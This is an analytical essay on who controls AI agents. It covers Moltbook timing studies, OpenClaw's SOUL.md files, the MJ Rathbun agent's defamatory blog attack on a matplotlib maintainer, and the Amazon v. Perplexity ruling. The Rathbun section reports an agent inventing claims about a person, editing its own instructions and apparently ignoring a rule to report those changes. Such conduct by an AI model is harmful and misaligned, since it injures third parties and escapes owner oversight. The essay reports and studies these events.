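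Li's method can fail to recognize an agent that is posting on its own. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default and that Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every 30 minutes, whereas Li assumed at least four hours. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and posts at random on one waking in four would have a long-run coefficient of about 0.87, which is unclear under Li's method. It would have to post on more than three wakings in four to fall below 0.5. An agent on a laptop can even look human. If it posts every hour for eight hours and the owner then closes the laptop until the next morning, its coefficient is about 1.8, although nobody told it what to write.

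The account that Li identified as the origin of the consciousness episode appears to be Dominus, which Lewis examined separately. Li had left comments out of the timing calculation because agents often comment in reaction to others. Lewis checked them and found that, on the site's first night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than a person could type it. Lewis concedes that the timing of Dominus's consciousness post proves nothing either way. The owner could have prompted that post and left the comments to the agent.

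Fast posting shows that a program submitted the comments, but not who decided what the program should do. Li also found four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on February 5. That was about a third of all comments in the first ten days. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script. Lewis treats machine-speed comments as evidence that a person was not controlling an account, while Li treats machine-like coordination as evidence that a person was. Both can be right about the accounts they studied, because a person who writes a script controls what it does without typing any of the comments.

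An owner can also tell an agent to do something on a schedule, such as praise the Church of Molt every four hours. The account's coefficient would then be close to zero, and Li's method would classify it as autonomous. Li acknowledged that an operator could imitate the heartbeat by scheduling prompts, but thought most people wouldn't make the effort. OpenClaw does the scheduling automatically, though, so an owner only has to add the order to the checklist.

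Li had no accounts whose true source of control was known, so the next best test was to compare timing with other signs of human involvement, such as promotional content or a throwaway owner account. In the first ten days of data, the share of owners with no followers on X rose from 18.3% for accounts with the most regular timing to 28.5% for those with the most irregular. Across all the categories, though, the association was very weak. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 both for timing and content and for timing and ownership. Li still described the signals as converging in one part of the paper, but in another relied on Moltbook's shutdown as the main validation.

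### The shutdown as a test

Moltbook went offline after the breach, for 44 hours according to Li. It then reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each agent by hand before it could post again. Li reported that 87.7% of the accounts that returned soonest were irregular, compared with a baseline of 36.9%, and took this to confirm that the method could tell human-operated agents from autonomous ones.

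The reset undermines that reading. Even an autonomous agent could not return by itself, so the order of return measures how quickly owners reconnected their agents. Owners who reconnect quickly may also prompt their agents more often, which would fit Li's conclusion, but they may equally be enthusiasts who then leave their agents alone.

The baseline is also out of date. It matches an earlier, ten-day version of the analysis, which required only three posts per account and classed 2,877 of 7,807 accounts (36.9%) as irregular. The fourteen-day version classed 54.8% as irregular. Using that figure as the baseline reduces the excess among early returners from 51 percentage points to 33. A proper comparison would classify the returning accounts and the baseline accounts under the same rules.

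The shutdown may also have distorted the measure itself. It left a gap of at least 44 hours in the record of every account that posted both before and after it, but not in the records of other accounts. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but does not mention removing this one. If it stayed in, an agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would have a coefficient of about 1.6 and count as human-influenced. This effect alone could produce much of the difference between early returners and the baseline.

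Even the dates are uncertain. According to Li, the shutdown lasted nearly 68 hours, from 17:35 on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3. But Lewis, using another dataset, quotes two eudaemon_0 posts dated February 1, when Moltbook should have been offline. Perhaps the site was down for only some users, which would make the shutdown a much messier experiment.

Li's other evidence from the shutdown is a change in what posts were about. Manifestos against humanity and similar content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.14%, which Li attributed to people not bothering to start them again. The share of posts containing the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, but Li attributed that to an interruption in the website's suggestions to agents. Li therefore counted only the first drop as evidence of human prompting, although the two drops were similar.

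Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warned that errors might remain. Still, very even gaps between posts over many days are good evidence that a schedule triggered them, and the search for origins gave reasonable grounds to doubt that machines had spontaneously founded a religion. But the 54.8% figure should not be read as the share of accounts whose posts people wrote or ordered.

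### The files that shape an agent

Timing cannot settle who was in control, partly because owners can influence an agent long before it posts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions in ordinary text files. SOUL.md sets the agent's character, tone and limits, and IDENTITY.md gives its name and how it describes itself. AGENTS.md has its working rules, HEARTBEAT.md has a checklist for each time it wakes, and MEMORY.md has what it should remember. The software feeds these files to the AI model on every turn. If Dana's member had used OpenClaw, his request for "brief and firm" replies could have been a line in SOUL.md that affected every later message.

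People other than the owner can also write these lines. By mid-2026, OpenClaw's default SOUL.md began, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents start a discussion about life as an agent. Lewis thinks wording like this, more than the AI model's training, explains why so many agents wrote in a reflective tone. An agent that muses about consciousness may therefore be following a stranger's template, even if its owner never asked it to. Lewis did not test this, and Li found that only about 3% of posts closely matched the topics Moltbook suggested.

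Wilson and colleagues tested the files directly by running thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. Each agent woke on a schedule about 400 times. Four agents had different versions of SOUL.md but the same AI model, and a control agent kept the standard file. Oracle, which was told to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged 9 words per post or comment, compared with 92 for the control agent and 261 for Explainer. Contrarian, written to argue, used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the control agent. Changing the AI model instead of the personality produced a smaller range of average lengths, from 96 to 216 words.

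Each personality had only one agent, so some of the differences may be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference in length. The prompt that woke the agents included a reminder to follow their SOUL.md personality, which probably strengthened the effect. The agents posted on a schedule without anyone approving individual posts, but people had chosen much of what made each agent recognizable. The researchers did not let agents edit their own SOUL.md, to prevent the kind of drift others had reported in agents such as MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a software maintainer.

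Owners also influence agents without writing instructions. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts on 43 features, such as subject matter, sentiment, word length and use of capital letters. Agents resembled their owners on 37 of the 43. The resemblance was slight, with a typical correlation of about 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match. Earlier research estimated the consistency of one person's style across two platforms at only 0.10 to 0.15.

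Agents still resembled their owners when the owners had left the public description blank. Luo and colleagues suggest that agents pick up their owners' habits from everyday conversations and from files on the owner's computer. The researchers could not see the agents' private configuration files, so some of these owners may have described themselves there. About a third of the agents also revealed personal information about their owners, such as their jobs, health or finances, that was not in the agents' public descriptions. Most owners presumably did not want this, so an owner can be the source of a post's content without having chosen to publish it.

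People posing as their own agents could have produced the resemblance, so Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis without the suspicious accounts. Li's cutoff of 1.0 flagged 20.1% of the agents, while a test that combined several signs, such as long silences and little activity at night, flagged 8.8%. The 20.1% is much lower than Li's 54.8%, at least partly because it is a share of all the matched agents, half of which had posted no more than twice. Most of the resemblance remained after either exclusion, although one test flagged more than twice as many accounts in the same sample as the other.

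*MoltNet* (2026) gives a reason not to overrate configuration. It followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that their behavior matched their declared personas only weakly, and the match weakened as they interacted more. After receiving many upvotes, agents posted more and strayed further from their personas. A declared persona may differ from what an owner wrote in SOUL.md, and other accounts have much more opportunity to influence an agent during a month on a live forum than they did during Wilson and colleagues' one-week study.

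### What owners say they did

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, September 2026) reports interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, drawn from those whose agents posted on a regular schedule. Of the surveyed owners, 94% had changed their agent's setup at some point, 53% had supplied material of their own, and 45% had given the agent a persona. About two-thirds made changes at least weekly, so accounts whose timing looked automated often had a person regularly adjusting them.

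The owners steered their agents in different ways. One wanted to see what his agent would do "when I'm not involved", but had prepared it with long conversations about culture and about books that had influenced him, which he called giving it "a library card". Another had his agent write about the cost of food, then broadened its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive. A third used his agent to promote his professional platform and did not much care what it wrote as long as it earned upvotes and nobody flagged it as spam.

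It is hard to say whether these owners or their agents wrote the posts. The first owner chose what the agent had read, the second chose its subject, and the third chose its purpose. None of them said they steered mainly by controlling individual posts. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories, people blamed the user who chose only the goal much less than the user who also chose the method. If people judged these owners in the same way, they would hold them partly responsible for a harmful post, and the promoter's indifference to what his agent wrote would hardly reduce his blame.

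Lai and colleagues also had owners pass four questions to their agents and return the answers unedited. One agent said of its posts, "the shape is his, but the voice is mine." The agent that promoted a business answered, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." Both answers plausibly describe mixed control, but they are weak evidence for it because the owners had configured the agents.

The owners who took part were unusual. The researchers chose most of them because their agents wrote distinctive posts, all 11 interviewees were men, and most worked in technology. Fewer than one in five owners invited to the survey gave a usable answer. People who ran spam accounts, or who wrote posts themselves and passed them off as an agent's, had little reason to reply. Owners who took part might also have been reluctant to admit writing the posts that led the researchers to choose them.

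Moltbook cannot check what they say, because it does not record whether an owner drafted or edited a post before the agent published it. The prompts and configuration files that could show this are on the owner's computer or with the company that runs the AI model.

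## An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer, and who wrote it

Two weeks after Moltbook opened, MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that had spent some of its early days there, published an attack on a software maintainer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and its operator had set it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. People still disagree about who was behind the attack, because the operator is anonymous and the records that would settle the question are private.

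### From a rejected patch to an anonymous operator

The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library that Python programmers use to draw charts. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a shared program. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four blog posts under that title, people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and its maintainers were struggling with a large number of poor contributions written by AI.

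Shambaugh had found a way to make part of the library slightly faster. He measured the gain, wrote up the solution and left the coding as an exercise for beginners. At 23:54 UTC on February 10, 2026, MJ Rathbun's account, crabby-rathbun, submitted the change on GitHub, the website that hosts matplotlib's code. Willison (2026) called the code "clearly AI generated" and noticed that the account's profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent.

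Shambaugh closed the submission. Matplotlib required a person who understood the code to be involved in every new contribution, and an AI would not learn anything from a beginner's exercise. Shambaugh later explained that the maintainers also decided the speed improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code to be worth the effort, so they would not have accepted anyone's version.

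At 05:21 UTC on February 11, the account published an article of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had looked through Shambaugh's own contributions to matplotlib and used them to call him a hypocrite. It also wrote that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as facts. Two minutes after publishing the article, it posted a link in the matplotlib discussion. At 05:38 the account published a second post, crabby-rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). The post's "next steps" included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and collecting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". By 05:47 the account was working on a different project.

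Shambaugh replied in the discussion that he couldn't tell how much a person had overseen this. The agent then apologized there and on its blog, but the article stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog and readers had not seen his account or the full discussion.

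Six days after the article, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reprinted in part. The operator called the agent "a kind of social experiment" and said it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It switched between AI models from several companies so no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to set its own timed reminders to check for replies, look for projects and submit code, and to blog often so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the anger over the article, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

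The operator denied ordering the article or reading it beforehand. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding lines suggest that the operator left out a "not". The operator also gave a conditional apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

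### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator ordering, reading or approving it. In that case, he thought, the operator may have written a combative SOUL.md, OpenClaw's character file, and then neglected to monitor the result. Or the agent may have gradually made the file combative through its own edits, which OpenClaw's default file encourages ("This file is yours to evolve"). He gave no separate odds for these two explanations and thinks the truth is somewhere between them.

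He thought there was a 20% chance that the operator told the agent to write the article, or saw what it was doing and approved. He gave the remaining 5% to the possibility that a person pretending to be an AI wrote the article or prompted a chatbot for it by hand.

These figures depend on where Shambaugh drew the line between a human's act and an agent's. In his second post, he put direct human prompting in the same category as a SOUL.md that told the agent to retaliate. In his final odds, he counted a combative SOUL.md as autonomous operation. Under the earlier grouping, some of the 75% would move to the human side, with no new evidence about what happened.

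### The evidence for each

Most of Shambaugh's evidence for autonomy concerns the speed and style of the work. A volunteer, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to collect the account's public activity, and Shambaugh found that it had been active for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It had published the article eight hours in. The two hostile posts, each around 1,000 words and full of research into his past work, came too close together for a person to have written them by hand. They had the em-dashes, bold type and headings typical of AI text. The operator's own statement rambled, had spelling mistakes, and used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it in a word processor.

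From 05:38 to 15:37 UTC on February 11, the account published a blog post every two hours, at 37 or 38 minutes past the hour, so a timer almost certainly triggered them. The second hostile post fits this schedule, and its title may refer to the two hours it covered. The first, published at 05:21, doesn't fit, so something else prompted the agent to write it, perhaps a reminder to check for replies or a message from the operator.

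Other evidence makes it less likely that a troll was behind the attack. Nobody had much reason to expect the article to attract attention. The agent also apologized and attacked no one else, which is odd behavior for a troll. An operator who had been watching would probably have taken the article down after the apology.

The instructions in SOUL.md could have led the agent to attack without an order. They included "Don't stand down" and a warning not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and the file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and its "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole." The operator and the agent both seem to have worked on the file, since mistakes such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment" look human and other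 lines read like AI prose. The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, and suspected that some of the changes came from Moltbook. But the file also included an instruction to tell the user about any change, so either the agent ignored it or the operator was not reading the agent's reports.

The case for a directed attack rests largely on doubts about the operator, who is anonymous, apologized half-heartedly and could have invented the whole statement, including SOUL.md. The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, had six days to come forward, and may have wanted to take advantage of the excitement around OpenClaw. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site. Its price rose and then collapsed, so someone could have made money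 from the affair, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created the coin. One of his readers, Évelyne, thought the article was too unlike the agent's other posts to be the agent's own idea, and suggested that the operator had been posing as MJ Rathbun and took the rejection personally.

Shambaugh gives two reasons to think a person posing as an AI wrote the attack. The first is that no such attack had happened before. But this is evidence against any agent attacking unprompted, so it also makes it more likely that a person directed an agent to attack. The second is an estimate that people masquerading as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. This misreads Ning Li's figure, which is the share of classifiable accounts whose timing looked human-influenced.

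### One piece of evidence, worked through

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move such odds. It multiplies the probability of each explanation before seeing the evidence by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose someone initially gives each of the three explanations an equal chance, and then learns of the 59-hour run. Nobody has measured how likely such a run is under each explanation, so the percentages here are illustrative. An agent acting on its own might produce a run like this 60% of the time. An agent whose owner had ordered an attack might do so just as often, because it would keep working through the night after getting the order. A person pretending to be an agent might manage it 5% of the time, perhaps with the help of a script.

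| Explanation | Before | Chance of a 59-hour run (illustrative) | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted alone | 33.3% | 60% | 0.200 | 48% |
| Operator directed or approved it | 33.3% | 60% | 0.200 | 48% |
| Person posing as an AI | 33.3% | 5% | 0.017 | 4% |

The run nearly rules out a human impostor, but it doesn't help decide whether the agent acted on its own or under orders. Shambaugh called it good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but it is only good evidence that software was running the account. The same is true of the writing style and the speed, because an agent under orders would also write fast and use a lot of em-dashes.

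Shambaugh's final odds that the agent acted alone, rather than at a person's direction, are 75 to 20, or 3.75 to 1. To reach those odds, someone who started with even odds would need other evidence that is 3.75 times as likely if the agent acted alone as if a person directed it. Someone who first thought a directed attack three times as likely, perhaps because no agent was known to have done this before, would need evidence more than 11 times as likely.

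The remaining evidence is hard to push that far. An operator who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too, so the denial is weak evidence. Opportunists might have launched the cryptocurrency no matter who wrote the article, so the launch is almost no evidence either way. The apology and the absence of further attacks do favor autonomy, though an operator alarmed by the reaction might also have told the agent to apologize and stop. Several items, including the denial, the published SOUL.md and the account of the short messages, depend on the operator being honest. If the operator lied about one, the others are suspect too, so multiplying them together as if they were independent would exaggerate their weight. Autonomy still looks like the best single explanation, but 75% is a personal judgment, and reasonable people could put the probability well below that.

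### What would settle it

The most useful record would be the log of everything the agent received between Shambaugh's rejection and 05:21. If it contains a reminder to check GitHub and no message from the operator, the agent chose to attack, but if it contains an order or an approved draft, the operator did. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), similarly objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

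The operator could doctor any log they supply. If the model ran on a company's servers, that company may have a more reliable copy, because OpenClaw sent it the instructions that led to the article and the version of SOUL.md then in use, and the operator could not have altered the company's copy. But the operator would have to identify the company, and the company would have to have kept the data. The operator's use of several companies made this record harder to obtain.

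Choosing between Shambaugh's two versions of autonomy would require the edit history of SOUL.md, which he asked for before the operator came forward. He also asked anyone claiming to be the agent's operator to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not that their story was true.

The agent's own account partly matches the operator's. Before the operator came forward, the agent commented on GitHub that its instructions to "not waste tokens arguing" had come after the matplotlib incident. But it also wrote that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on.

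### Giving the order and carrying it out

If the operator's statement is true, they gave the agent a purpose and a personality, and the agent chose what to do. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories, people rated the blame of a user who set only the goal at about 50 out of 100. Another of their experiments, published in March 2026, reversed the human and AI roles to test how much such judgments depend on the user being human.

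The 160 British and American participants read that an AI had given an instruction and a man named Henry Brown had hacked into bank accounts. For 78 of them, the AI had told him to get money by breaking into a particular bank. For the other 82, it had told him only to "generate money quickly", and hacking was his idea. Carro and Lagnado compared their answers with those of about 110 people from the earlier experiment, who had read the same stories with Brown giving the instruction and the AI doing the hacking. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the losses and how much it was to blame:

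| Instruction | Instructor → executor | Cause: instructor | Cause: executor | Blame: instructor | Blame: executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hack the bank" | Human → AI | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| "Hack the bank" | AI → human | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| "Make money" | Human → AI | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| "Make money" | AI → human | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction was to hack the bank, the human got about 87 points of blame whether he gave the order or followed it. When the instruction was only to make money, most of the blame went to whoever thought of hacking, but a human got 94 points for the idea and an AI got 74. A human who had only given the instruction to make money got about twice as much blame as an AI that had given it.

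The two groups took part in separate experiments, and the second was older on average (45 versus 38), so age or some other difference between the groups may explain part of these gaps. The largest gaps are probably too big to explain this way.

MJ Rathbun's operator most resembles the human in the third row. If people accepted the operator's account, they would probably give the agent more blame but still hold the operator about half to blame. If they learned that the operator had ordered the attack, the first row suggests that the operator's blame would rise to nearly 90 and the agent's would fall. Shambaugh's 20% includes the possibility that the agent drafted the article and the operator posted it, and the second row may apply to that case. People might then blame the operator about as heavily as if the operator had ordered the attack, even though the idea was the agent's. This is an extrapolation,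 because no participant read a story about a draft.

The operator also had more chances to intervene than Brown, who gave one instruction and heard nothing more until the money was gone. MJ Rathbun reported back and asked how to respond, but the operator told it not to ask. The operator made a habit of turning down these easy chances to prevent harm, which would count against them in Malle and colleagues' model of blame.

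Carro and Lagnado came closer to this situation in another experiment with 160 people. In one of its stories, Brown asked the AI to make money and went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it. The developer had also skimped on security testing. Participants gave Brown about 36 points of blame, compared with 50 when the story didn't mention supervision, and considered the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. The developer's presence probably drew blame away from Brown. Because the story combined the developer's fault with the shopping trip, the experiment can't show how much blame people assign for leaving an AI unattended.

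In a final experiment, the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user who had only asked for money dropped to 28. MJ Rathbun was also divided this way, between OpenClaw and models from several companies. An operator who stresses how many pieces of software were involved may therefore be blamed less, even though the operator put them together.

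### Whether it matters who wrote it

Shambaugh concluded that "the exact scenario doesn't matter" to anyone but safety researchers. Whoever wrote the article, it showed that personal attacks now take little effort to produce and are hard to trace. He also thinks they work, given how many commenters believed this one. He argued that one person with a hundred agents could affect thousands of people, where one person could previously ruin only a few lives at a time. Learning that the agent acted on its own wouldn't reassure him. If an agent can drift into writing such an article by editing its own instructions, a malicious person could easily produce the same behavior on purpose.

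A reader who signed as "ag" replied that who did it is "very important". ag thought the operator most likely wanted to punish a maintainer and frighten others, and that the uncertainty helps such people pass off a deliberate attack as a bug that someone is working to fix. Even if ag is wrong about this operator, anyone who wanted to attack someone would have a reason to use an agent if "the agent did it" always ended the inquiry.

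Who wrote the attack also affects how to prevent the next one. If the operator ordered it, the remedy is to find and punish such operators. If it came from the agent, punishing people would help only by making them more careful. Several of Shambaugh's readers therefore suggested changes to the software, such as holding every public post as a draft until the owner approves it. Shambaugh said in an online discussion that an attack with little prompting would be worse than one a person steered.

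Who wrote the article can matter to the victim, too. Shambaugh wrote that, because he already knew the author was an AI agent, he understood that the article did not come from "an obsessive human who might wish me physical harm". If he had believed a person was behind it, he would have had to consider his safety. His claim holds best for the damage to his reputation, because an employer who found the article would read the same accusations whoever had written them. It is less convincing for danger, punishment and prevention.

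### The case that the operator was negligent

Schneider (2026), in *The Scott Shambaugh Situation Clarifies How Dumb We Are Acting*, called on the person responsible to "take responsibility. Personally", and on everyone to stop treating useful gadgets like people. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, on the security company Sysdig's community site, dismisses the operator's apology as little more than an admission of having "unleashed the agent without supervision". A reader of Shambaugh's blog compared the operator to someone who pulls a trigger without looking, hits someone and then denies being at fault.

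The argument for negligence is that the operator gave an agent its own accounts and a public blog, let it deal with strangers, told it not to stand down, and arranged not to read what it published. Requiring approval for posts that named a person would have taken almost no effort. The defense is that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The instructions were mild, the agent's job was to fix code, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a laboratory.

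That defense has some force for the hours before 05:21 on February 11. But an operator can be careless without foreseeing the exact harm, and it was predictable that an agent told to push back and blog often would eventually write something unfair about someone who turned it down. The defense has no force for the six days afterwards. Once the agent reported the reaction to the article, the operator knew what it had done and could have deleted the post and stopped the program, but instead told it to be more professional. So even if the agent alone was the source of control for the article, the operator is responsible for leaving it online.

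An operator can switch an agent off, so one argument for the operator in the agent's GitHub comment is wrong. The argument is that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. MJ Rathbun stopped working on GitHub within about a day of Shambaugh asking the operator to shut it down.

The law might judge the operator differently than the public does. A reader named Alex Z pointed out that blackmail requires intent, so someone who only told an agent to contribute code would probably not be guilty if it blackmailed somebody. Civil claims can rest on carelessness instead. California bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, so the operator's best defense to a civil claim there would probably be that the attack was unforeseeable.

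Any such claim would need a named defendant. Shambaugh contrasts his case with an error in the news site Ars Technica's coverage of it. A reporter there used AI and published quotations that Shambaugh had never said. The site admitted the mistake, the reporter apologized, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with. With MJ Rathbun, people could be angry only at an account, which is why Shambaugh wants rules that let people trace an agent to its operator. He found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

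## Amazon v. Perplexity: who visits a website when an AI agent shops there

Scott Shambaugh would have had to identify MJ Rathbun's operator before he could sue. Amazon knew whom to sue when an AI agent began shopping in its store against its wishes, because the agent came from a known company, Perplexity. The question in court was whether Perplexity itself had visited Amazon's website or only Perplexity's customers had.

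Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can find and buy a product on Amazon when the user asks. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and repeated this after the Assistant appeared there.

### The line in which a browser says what it is

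Whenever a browser requests a page from a website, it sends a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the program, for instance Chrome on a Windows computer. Websites use the string to choose a suitable layout and to block programs they don't want. Whoever writes the browser can put any text there, so the string doesn't prove which program sent it. Some newer schemes for agents use cryptographically signed identification, which is harder to fake.

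Amazon wanted Comet to indicate in this string when a user had switched on the Assistant, and Perplexity declined. In a cease-and-desist letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had identified itself as Google Chrome. According to the letter, Amazon blocked the Assistant in August, but Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours.

Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse, because the string would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. Without it, the Assistant's requests looked like ordinary ones from a customer's computer, made through an account that the customer had logged into. Amazon called this a disguise, and its complaint compared Perplexity to an intruder who had used "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*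 (2025).

### How the Assistant buys a drill

Suppose the member who never returned the tool library's drill has lost it, and asks the Assistant to buy a replacement on Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) and PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* describe what happens next:

1. Comet, on the member's laptop, requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon's server sends the page to the laptop.
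2. The Assistant takes a screenshot, or a copy of the code behind the page, and sends it from the laptop to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send an instruction back to the laptop, such as which drill to click on.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in Comet, and Comet sends the resulting request to Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the member has bought the drill. Perplexity says that its computers never contact Amazon's, and that the Assistant sends Perplexity only information the user could see in the browser window.

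This is mixed control, because the member chose the goal and Perplexity's servers determined the clicks. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court as writing that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions. On Amazon's checkout page, the decision about which button to press traces back to Perplexity, but the network traffic traces back only to the member's laptop.

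### A ban that never took effect

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) summarizes the dispute as one over Perplexity's failure to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, an anti-hacking law, and on California's counterpart. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or exceeded the authorization it had, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

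Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds a party while the case is pending. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court granted it, though she thought the question was close. According to the JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, she distinguished a user's consent from the platform's authorization. A customer could let the Assistant into an account, but Amazon could still bar it from the website.

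The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order by seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that on March 30 the court paused the order for the length of the appeal.

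Three judges heard the appeal in June. One of them, Eric Tung, offered an analogy that favored Amazon, saying that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in. According to a news report on Stockopedia, he added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, 2026, the panel threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts from the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court defined in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's because they communicated only with the user's computer.

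The panel also rejected the idea that Perplexity itself accessed Amazon through the Assistant, as a burglar might send a robot through a window. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but this did not count as access.

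The word "whoever" does not by itself settle who accessed Amazon. The legal definition the panel cited, quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, covers companies as well as individuals. It rules out the Assistant but leaves both Perplexity and the shopper. The choice between them depended on the technical path, because the browser ran on the shopper's machine and sent every request to Amazon. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own computers and only shown the shopper the results, the same reading of "whoever" could have meant that Perplexity accessed Amazon.

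The panel also relied on this path in dealing with two earlier cases about Facebook. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures liable for accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges saw a difference because Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The earlier court had also spent most of its analysis on authorization and had largely assumed access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district judge had found no access by a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The panel admitted that the Assistant is more active than BrandTotal's extension, because it clicks and buys, but neither product's maker contacted the platform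 from its own servers.

The judges supported their reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the same words define the crime. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity's access were illegal, its users might be guilty of helping it commit a crime, and they doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with an AI browser.

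California's law was harder for Perplexity because it defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes a computer "to be accessed", which seems to describe servers that choose the clicks. The panel answered that the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. This step is the most open to question, because the user's request and the servers' instruction both help to cause each click.

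Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm a later judgment couldn't repair. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price and raised security concerns, but the judges found the evidence weak. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

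### What the judges left open

The judges decided only what "access" means in two anti-hacking laws, for this Assistant, on the evidence so far. The opinion states, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges found only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and the case went back to the district court.

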